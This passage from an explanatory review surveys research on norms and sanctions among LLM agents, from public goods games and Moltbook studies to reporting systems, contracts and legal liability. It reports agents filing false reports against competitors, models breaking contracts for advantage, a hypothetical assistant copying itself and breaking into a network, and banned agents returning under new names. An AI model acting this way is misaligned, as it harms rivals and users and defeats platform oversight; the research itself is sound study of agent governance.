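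The researchers ran these now old models between January and March 2025, and newer reasoning models may behave differently. Reasoning is also not the only possible cause of free-riding. The prompt named the public goods game and didn't say what the agents should aim for, so a model that had learned the textbook analysis might have treated the game as an exercise with a known answer. However, Llama and o1-mini behaved in broadly the same way when the researchers presented the game as a story.

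Differences between the games explain some of the conflict with the newer results. In the public goods game, contributing nothing is the dominant choice. In the collective-risk game, contributing an equal share can be an equilibrium once the risk reaches one half, and players can use the target to work out how much to contribute. That experiment also used versions of Qwen and Grok that don't produce a chain of reasoning.

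It also matters whom agents punish. In Teo's game, the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters tended to punish high contributors, while the largest model tended to punish low ones. This pattern is unstable, since the 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors more in the first round but high contributors more over the whole game. The program that read the models' answers also counted any it couldn't interpret as a decision not to punish, so there was probably more punishment than recorded.

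The models showed almost no sign of revenge, since being punished in one round was nearly unrelated to punishing others in the next. Teo contrasts this with people, whose antisocial punishment he describes as retaliation. But the later study of the sixteen cities found that revenge explained little of that punishment among people, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks.

### Rules that agents write for themselves

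A group could write down a rule instead of leaving each agent to decide whom to punish. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026) compared rules that agents voted for with rules that an outside search found for them. In their public goods game, six agents each received 10 tokens a round for 40 rounds. All used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025. The researchers multiplied the contributions by 1.5 and divided them equally. An agent could also spend up to three tokens punishing another, who lost three tokens for each one spent.

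Some groups had no written rules. In others, each agent could propose up to two changes to the rules every ten rounds, and the group adopted those that won a majority. A third set of groups received rules from an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly revised sets of rules and a program kept those that scored well in trial games.

The search produced three short rules for this game. Agents should contribute all 10 tokens, spend one token to punish a player who contributed less, and announce each round that they will contribute in full. Agents with these rules contributed nearly all their tokens.

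Agents that wrote their own rules never proposed that one player should pay to punish another. The researchers count 30 such runs, but only ten used the public goods game. The other twenty used a resource-gathering game and a trading game, and players in the trading game could not punish one another.

The agents adopted some kind of penalty in 29 of the 30 runs, such as a 5 per cent charge for contributing too little. They wrote these rules as if an official would apply them, but the simulation had no such official, and the agents did not decide who would apply them instead.

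Niranjani and colleagues think punishment explains much of the advantage of the evolved rules. But those rules also included an explicit instruction to contribute everything, and LLM agents may simply follow the instructions in their prompts. The researchers did not test the rules without the punishment clause, which would have separated the two explanations.

The researchers' own figures also give reason to doubt that agents punish only when a rule tells them to. The table shows each group's average wealth, calculated from the published scores, as a percentage of what it would have been if nobody had contributed or punished. The columns give the number by which the researchers multiplied contributions.

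| | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No written rules** | 95% | 87% | 84% |
| **Rules the agents voted for** | 113% | 97% | 88% |
| **Rules from the evolutionary search** | 148% | 100% | 75% |

When the multiplier is 1, contributing only moves tokens around and punishment is the only action that destroys them, so without punishment every figure in that column should be 100 per cent. Groups without rules fell 13 per cent short, which corresponds to about 58 tokens spent on punishment per run. Groups that voted on their rules apparently spent about 11, and groups with the evolved rules almost none. The researchers report that no tokens were spent on punishment in any of these runs, but their overall scores are too low for that, by about the amount this much punishment would subtract.

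The agents probably paid to punish, although they never wrote punishment into their rules. They may have done it to make somebody else poorer rather than to enforce anything, because the simulation eliminated the poorest player every ten rounds. At a multiplier of 1.5, groups without rules did slightly worse than if they had neither contributed nor punished.

In the last column, agents keep following a good rule after it has stopped being useful. The multiplier is 0.75, so every contributed token makes the group poorer, yet agents with the evolved rules kept contributing and lost a quarter of their wealth. Groups that voted on their own rules lost half as much. An inherited norm could also keep a human group doing something that harms it, but people would probably notice eventually that they were getting poorer.

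### Whether apparent norms rest on expectations

Agents that all contribute the same amount may be following a norm, copying one another, or producing the same default answer. On Bicchieri's account, a norm requires expectations about what others do and about what they think one should do. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, tried to measure such expectations in LLM agents. Twelve agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds in groups of four. After each round, the researchers privately asked each agent what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable.

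As the game went on, agents came to agree more about which contributions were typical and which were acceptable, though they agreed more about what was typical. An agent that had contributed less than it called acceptable tended to contribute more in the next round. Its next contribution moved by about a fifth of a token for every token of difference. This held for small models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The effect was close to zero for GPT-4o-mini, which gave no answer to the question about acceptable contributions a quarter of the time.

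Asking the questions raised average contributions by 0.58 to 1.39 tokens out of 10, depending on the model. Each agent's next prompt then included its answers, and agents had standing instructions to adjust to "observations, evaluations, expectations, and payoffs". An agent that moved towards its stated expectation was therefore partly following instructions. The question about acceptable conduct concerned the agent's own standard, whereas Bicchieri's theory concerns what people believe *others* expect of them.

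In some versions of the experiment, agents could mildly sanction one another through ratings given after each round. Low ratings made it harder to get into a group or, in extreme cases, excluded an agent from the game. Agents gave lower ratings to those who contributed less than the rest of their group, but low contributors barely changed their behaviour in response, and fewer than 1 per cent of agents were ever excluded. Discussion before each round affected agents several times as much as the ratings did. It also helped human groups more than any other feature that Alsobay and colleagues varied.

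The researchers tested whether the pattern would survive a shock by replacing four of the twelve agents with newcomers whose standard for an acceptable contribution was half the group's. The gap between newcomers and old members almost disappeared within five rounds when the replacement came after 20 rounds, but took longer to close when it came after ten. The more established pattern was harder to disturb, which is consistent with a norm but also with agents copying the numbers in a longer history.

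All four models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. In *Exploit or conform?*, Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026) tested three recent open-weight models, Qwen 3.8, Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer. They told each model what percentage of a community believed cooperating was good, and asked it to choose on a user's behalf in a game played once with a stranger.

One of the games was Snowdrift, in which each player does best to cooperate if the other defects and to defect if the other cooperates. With the payoffs in this experiment, cooperating earns more on average than defecting if the other player's chance of cooperating is below two thirds. When the prompt included the community's belief but not why it mattered, the models tended to cooperate less as support for cooperation rose. They seem to have used the belief to predict what the other player would do, and defected when the other player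 was likely to cooperate.

When the prompt added that the user cared about money, conforming to the community and being consistent, the relationship reversed, and the models cooperated more as support for cooperation rose. In Bicchieri's terms, the community's belief became a reason to cooperate once the prompt gave the models a preference for meeting expectations, which people who follow norms already have.

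In the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated at a steady rate only when the prompt mentioned conformity and did not ask them to state their own belief. When they also had to declare publicly what others should do, they endorsed cooperation more often as the community's support for it grew, but kept defecting themselves. Heckathorn's hypocrites likewise demand conduct from others that they avoid themselves. Klingborg and colleagues suggest that stating the approved belief let the models conform without giving up the gains from defecting.

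### Agents rebuking one another on Moltbook

Researchers have also observed agents outside the laboratory, on Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit and restricted to AI agents. The site opened in January 2026, according to *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026). Agents post, comment on one another's posts and vote for those they favour. The sanctions available to them are mostly words and votes.

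*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) examined posts containing instructions for other agents. Posts with potentially risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies enforcing a norm, without any human moderator intervening.

*MoltNet* (2026) examines posts in a machine-readable format that spread into communities with other habits. At least one agent complained in 21 of 30 affected communities where agents discussed the intrusion, and in 30 of the 60 communities that discussed the posts without receiving any. The complaints in unaffected communities look like enforcement on behalf of others, which Bendor and Swistak thought stable norms require.

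A complaint is a sanction that takes very little effort, though, and a community needed only one to be counted. Language models are also trained on a lot of text in which people scold one another online, so an agent may produce a rebuke because rebukes usually follow such posts. These counts of replies can't show whether agents stop doing what others complain about, which is the important question for the theory.

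Data from across the site give some reason for doubt. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first weeks and concluded that social life there "largely fails to emerge". Almost 98 per cent of agents never posted in a community that matched their self-description, and most communities contained every topic in roughly equal proportions. Coleman expected sanctions to work among people with close and lasting relationships, whereas an agent that belongs to no particular community loses little when a community's members disapprove of it.

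## Designing sanctions for groups of AI agents

An agent on Moltbook has little reason to mind a rebuke, but a designer can give it more to lose. For example, a platform could remove agents that break its rules, without waiting for agents to invent their own punishments. Niranjani and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a mixed approach in which an outside search supplies the first rules and the agents amend them as conditions change.

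Someone still has to notice violations. Checking everything that thousands of agents do would be expensive, so a platform might ask the agents to report one another.

### Agents that report their competitors

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested sanctions in three simulated environments. In the marketing environment, agents advertise products on social media. Each of 64 simulated users votes for a favourite post every round, and an agent's reward is the number of votes it receives. In the chatbot environment, two agents answer the same request and five simulated users choose the better answer. In the fishing environment, agents share a lake of 3,000 fish and can each take up to 100 per round.

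Before they begin, all the agents read a list of norms that Ye and Steinhardt adapted from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's policies and a United Nations code of conduct for fisheries. The fishing norms deal with a familiar dilemma. If 20 agents each take 100 fish, the 1,000 that remain grow to 1,200, fewer than the agents can take in the next round, and the fishery collapses. The marketing norms, such as the ban on deceptive claims, are largely disjoint in Coleman's sense, because they restrain agents for the benefit of users. Honest agents also benefit, since they would otherwise lose votes to competitors who lie.

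Half the agents in each simulation were "bad", meaning they tended not to comply. In some simulations, the bad agents had extra training on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to advertising, chatbots or fish. In others, they had prompts telling them to win at all costs, and some of these prompts also encouraged them to misuse the reporting system. Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds, and an agent that the platform removed earned nothing afterwards.

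Under the simplest rule, the platform removed an agent after a single report. The specially trained bad agents responded by filing false reports, although nobody had trained them to do so. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

Reporting takes almost no effort in these games, and the reporter gains when a competitor is removed. If 16 agents share 64 votes, each gets 4 on average. Removing one raises the others' average to about 4.3, whether or not the removed agent did anything wrong. Competition therefore weakens the second-order free-rider problem, because agents want others punished, but it gives them the same reason to punish the innocent, which is known as antisocial punishment.

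In the fishing environment, the specially trained agents' reports were mostly accurate. Removing a greedy fisher saves more fish than removing a modest one, so even a selfish agent has reason to report the greedy one. Agents prompted to win at all costs were less selective, and their false reports eliminated most of the fishers within three rounds.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared this simplest rule, which they call Naive, with four others. Under Checked, a small language model called the verifier reads the accused agent's recent actions, and the platform removes the agent only if the verifier finds a clear violation. An agent that files a false report loses nothing when the verifier rejects it, and can file another in the next round.

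Backfire solves this problem by removing any agent whose report the verifier rejects. But it punishes honest mistakes as harshly as lies, and it also removes an agent that correctly reports a violation if the verifier wrongly rejects the report.

The remaining two mechanisms, RepVote and EscRepVote, give each agent a reputation as a reporter:

reputation = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *penalty*),

where *v* is the number of the agent's reports that the verifier has confirmed. A new agent has a reputation of 2/3. Under RepVote, the penalty is simply the number of false reports. Under EscRepVote, the first false report adds 3 to the penalty, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9, so the total rises from 3 to 9 to 18. For an agent that starts by filing only false reports, the results are these:

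| False reports | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reputation under RepVote** | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| **Reputation under EscRepVote** | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| **Confirmed reports needed to get back to 2/3, RepVote** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Confirmed reports needed to get back to 2/3, EscRepVote** | 0 | 6 | 18 | 36 |

Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and the verifier examines the case only when that score reaches 2/3. A newcomer's report is enough by itself. Under EscRepVote, an agent that has made one false report adds only 1/3, so the verifier won't examine the case until there is another report against the same target.

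Escalation is meant to stop agents from hiding lies among truthful reports. An agent that files 300 reports under RepVote can make 100 of them false and still have a reputation of 2/3. Under EscRepVote, it can make only nine false and keep that reputation. Ostrom found a similar escalation in communities that fined repeat offenders more heavily, but EscRepVote applies it to false accusers. They lose influence gradually, while an agent that violates a norm still faces removal the first time the verifier confirms a violation.

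### How well the reporting systems worked

The researchers scored each mechanism by comparing the shares of violators and compliant agents it removed. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. The twelve settings combined three environments with four kinds of bad agent. The table's first three columns of scores are for the bad agents with special training.

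| | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest score in twelve settings | Settings in which it came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0 |
| **Checked** | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 2 |
| **Backfire** | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 5 |
| **RepVote** | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1 |
| **EscRepVote** | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4 |

No mechanism came first in every setting. EscRepVote came first or second in eleven of the twelve, and missed second place by 0.01 in the other. Backfire came first most often, but only where prompts had encouraged agents to abuse the reporting system. It worked there because agents that lie constantly soon get themselves removed. Against the specially trained chatbots, it did worse than random removal. A designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect would therefore do better with EscRepVote, which also used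 less of the verifier's time than Checked in eight settings.

Small differences between these scores mean little. EscRepVote scored 2.76 in the marketing setting when each setting had eight simulations, but 3.40 in a separate comparison with four.

The scores also measure only whom the platform removed. They don't measure whether the threat of removal improved anyone's conduct or left the group better off, which are the effects the theory of norms claims. Because the researchers had trained or prompted the bad agents to misbehave, enforcement had to work mainly by expelling them, whereas Ullmann-Margalit and Coleman expected it to work mainly by deterrence.

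Another language model decided which agents had really violated the norms. It agreed with a more expensive model about 81 to 89 per cent of the time and tended to miss violations. An agent counted as a violator if it broke a norm even once in 15 rounds. The researchers did not test whether agents could trick the verifier. Both the users and the agents were simulated.

Ye and Steinhardt also took the list of norms as given, so their mechanisms would enforce a rule against undercutting a competitor's price as readily as a rule against lying. They suggest trying milder sanctions, such as a temporary suspension or reduced visibility, which would do less harm to wrongly accused agents but might deter fewer violations.

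### Repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts

Reporting and removal suit a platform that can watch and expel agents. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four other ways to sustain cooperation. They tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They prompted each model to maximise its own points.

The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and a traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5, and whoever names the lower price gets a bonus at the other's expense, so each wants to undercut the other.

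Under repetition, the same players have an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round, and they remember the last three rounds. Under reputation, they change partners every round but can see a new partner's record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's previous partners.

Under mediation, players can let a mediator choose for them according to a plan they have all read. Suppose the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate but defects for a player who delegates alone. If Column delegates, Row gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If Column doesn't delegate, Row gets the same either way. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and sometimes better. In Coleman's similar two-person solution, the players exchange control over their actions.

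Under a contract, players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. For both mediation and contracts, every agent proposed a version and the group voted on which to use.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, averaged over the four dilemmas. Universal defection counts as 0 and universal cooperation as 100 per cent. The last column comes from a simulation in which users keep switching to whichever models earn more.

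| | All models equally common | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 7% | 2% |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 32% | not tested |
| **Reputation, fuller record** | 23% | not tested |
| **Mediation** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, but universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on what the players expect one another to do.

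Mediation and contracts depend less on trust than repetition does, because under repetition one player has to cooperate first and hope that the other will do the same. Once a good plan is in force, an agent can see that cooperating is in its own interest without guessing what its partner will do. Only one agent has to propose a good plan, provided that the others recognise it and vote for it.

Reputation worked worst because the models used it poorly. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record, so a good record brought no reward. Showing them more of the record made matters worse, although theory suggests that a group needs this information to tell a defector from someone who justly punished a defector. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle longer records better.

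Contracts produced the most cooperation in the mixed group, but the gains were unequal. Gemini without reasoning earned 114 per cent of what it would have earned if every agent had cooperated, while Claude earned 56 per cent. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that these mechanisms could help agents collude against outsiders, as the pricing algorithms did.

### Contracts as a market in control rights

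Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, had already studied contracts between reinforcement learning agents. In their scheme, an agent proposes payments that depend on what everyone does. If all the agents accept, the payments happen automatically. The agents can still choose any action, but the contract changes what they earn from it.

Suppose anyone who defects in the original two-person game, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, must pay the other player 2.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

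| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

Cooperation is now dominant. The payment has to exceed 2, just as an ordinary penalty did, but it goes to the injured player, so it doesn't reduce the group's total payoff. Both players have a reason to sign, because without the contract they would both defect and each get 2.

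Coleman thought people would want a norm when they couldn't easily set up a market in rights to control an action. Contracts create such a market. In one of the researchers' games, apples grow only beside a clean river, but agents earn nothing for cleaning it. Under a contract, an agent that wants apples can pay another for each patch it cleans. Coleman's passers-by could likewise have paid the householder to clear the snow if bargaining had been easier.

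Bargaining may be easier for AI agents than for people. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) cites economists' speculation about a "Coasean Singularity", in which AI agents greatly reduce the cost of reaching agreements. Agents that could bargain so easily would need fewer norms to govern their dealings with one another, but outsiders would still need protection.

Requiring everyone's consent also prevents free riding on other people's contracts. In the four-player public goods game, Dan would like the others to sign a contract to contribute while he keeps his tokens. He can't free ride this way if the contract fails without his signature, though he can refuse to sign until they offer him more.

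Christoffersen and colleagues proved that, with a wide enough choice of contracts, self-interested agents will reach the highest possible total payoff in every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats. The theorem assumes that agents can observe the game fully and that the contract can identify and charge whoever deviates. The theorem also allows the agent that proposes the contract to keep all the gains. In the two-person game, Row could ask Column for a signing fee of 1, which would leave Column with 2, the same as without the contract, and Row with 4.

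Real agents may be able to break their contracts. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that language models violated agreements when it was to their advantage. The success of contracts in *CoopEval* therefore depended on automatic payment, and outside a simulation someone has to hold the money or have the power to collect it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* also found that the models negotiated less valuable contracts than a simple program that made concessions by a fixed rule. In the self-negotiated contracts experiment, agents did badly when their positions were unequal.

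### Sanctioning the running agent

In these experiments, a sanction takes away points that the agent was prompted or trained to collect. When a real company's agent breaks a rule, it is less obvious what a fine or a ban should target. It could target the running agent, the way developers train later versions, or the people behind the agent.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that human sanctions work through a person's body, assets and feelings, which an AI agent lacks in the ordinary sense, and concludes that punishing an agent afterwards has "no demonstrated effect" on what it does next. But deterrence works before the agent acts, and it doesn't require feelings. The models in *CoopEval* often cooperated because they could calculate that a contract made defection unprofitable. However, they were told to maximise their points. An agent told only to finish a task might ignore a fine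 that somebody else will pay.

Removing an agent stops it even if it is indifferent to punishment, unless its owner can restart it under another name. EscRepVote would give owners a reason to do this, because an agent with one false report has a reputation of 1/3, and returning as a newcomer would double it. Ye and Steinhardt's simulations did not test this because they did not let new agents join. A platform could start newcomers with a low reputation, but it would then give little weight to honest newcomers' reports.

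*Agents of Chaos* (2026) says that today's agents lack verifiable identities, which a platform would need to recognise a banned agent on its return. Platforms could also require a deposit, which an agent that broke the rules would lose and couldn't recover by restarting. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes agents that put up cryptocurrency as security against the harm they might do, with larger deposits for agents with bad reputations. The deposit has to be at least as large as the penalty needed to deter a violation.

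Courts sometimes sanction a thing when they can't reach its owner. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, point out that a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage, although nobody thinks the ship is conscious. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. A court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software. In their view, society can hold an agent responsible for harm without giving it a vote or settling whether it is conscious.

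But AI agents are harder to identify than ships. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection. The copies consult agents from other companies, and together they break into a defence contractor's network. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist. Even if the investigators find the user responsible, they may not know which agent to sanction.

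Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI agents would run and humans would own. Every official action would carry the company's digital certificate. The company could hold money and computing power, which agents need to pursue their goals, so the agents in charge would have a reason to avoid fines and to keep control away from agents that might waste the company's assets. In the long run, companies that chose their agents badly would run out of money.

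This argument assumes that agents have fairly stable goals and respond sensibly to the prospect of losing resources. The models that contributed the same amount whether the risk of disaster was 10 or 90 per cent give some reason to doubt this assumption. Competition might eventually favour agents that respond better, but the others could do a lot of harm first.

### Changing the training

Training can change a model and therefore every agent that later runs on it. Banning an agent from a platform doesn't change the model unless the model's developer uses the record of the violation in training.

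Arbel and colleagues compare training a model to scolding a puppy for urinating in the living room. The puppy may learn to avoid the living room and still think the bedroom is allowed. A model that developers penalise for one deceptive advertisement may likewise learn a narrower lesson than they intended.

Training can change conduct that a ban cannot, but its effects are hard to confine to the conduct that someone wanted to change. Ye and Steinhardt's bad agents were trained on poor advice and insecure code, yet they also filed false reports against their competitors. They filed more when the number of training examples rose from 10,000 to 20,000.

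### Holding people and firms responsible

Arbel and colleagues cite the legal scholar Jack Balkin for the opposing view that the law should address how to divide rights and duties among human beings. Balkin's view fits the theory of externalities. If an agent's misleading posts sell more of a firm's products, the firm gains and can replace the agent if it is banned. Making the firm pay for the harm gives it a reason to choose and supervise its agents more carefully.

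*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a legal standard of this kind for developers and the firms that deploy agents. They would be judged on whether they built in particular safeguards, such as giving users the information they need when an agent is about to do something risky. In one example, a personal agent allegedly committed its user to large sponsorship payments. A single permission the user gave during setup would not be enough to meet the standard.

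Arbel and colleagues accept that owners should sometimes be liable, but think this will not prevent enough harm. An owner may be abroad or bankrupt. Even a careful owner can't foresee or watch everything an agent does, and constant supervision would defeat the purpose of having an agent. They point out that the law punishes a shop assistant who commits murder rather than relying only on suing the shop.

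The comparison is weaker when the owner can switch the agent off. Liability gives a firm that can't supervise an agent a reason to consider not using it. Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar whom Arbel and colleagues cite, would go further and ban algorithms from running businesses, because he expects them to be useful mostly for crime.

*The Agent Economy* recommends making an agent's creator or operator liable at first, then relying increasingly on insurance and deposits. It opposes leaving all liability with creators and operators because they would keep agents under tight control, though people harmed by an agent may see tight control as an advantage.

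Finding the responsible firm can be difficult too. *Agents of Chaos* describes how responsibility spreads among owners, users and designers when agents trigger one another's behaviour. If courts can't tell whose agent caused the harm, they may fine careful firms as often as careless ones, which would give firms no reason to take care. *Acting with AI* proposes requiring developers or deployers to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, approvals and agents' actions.
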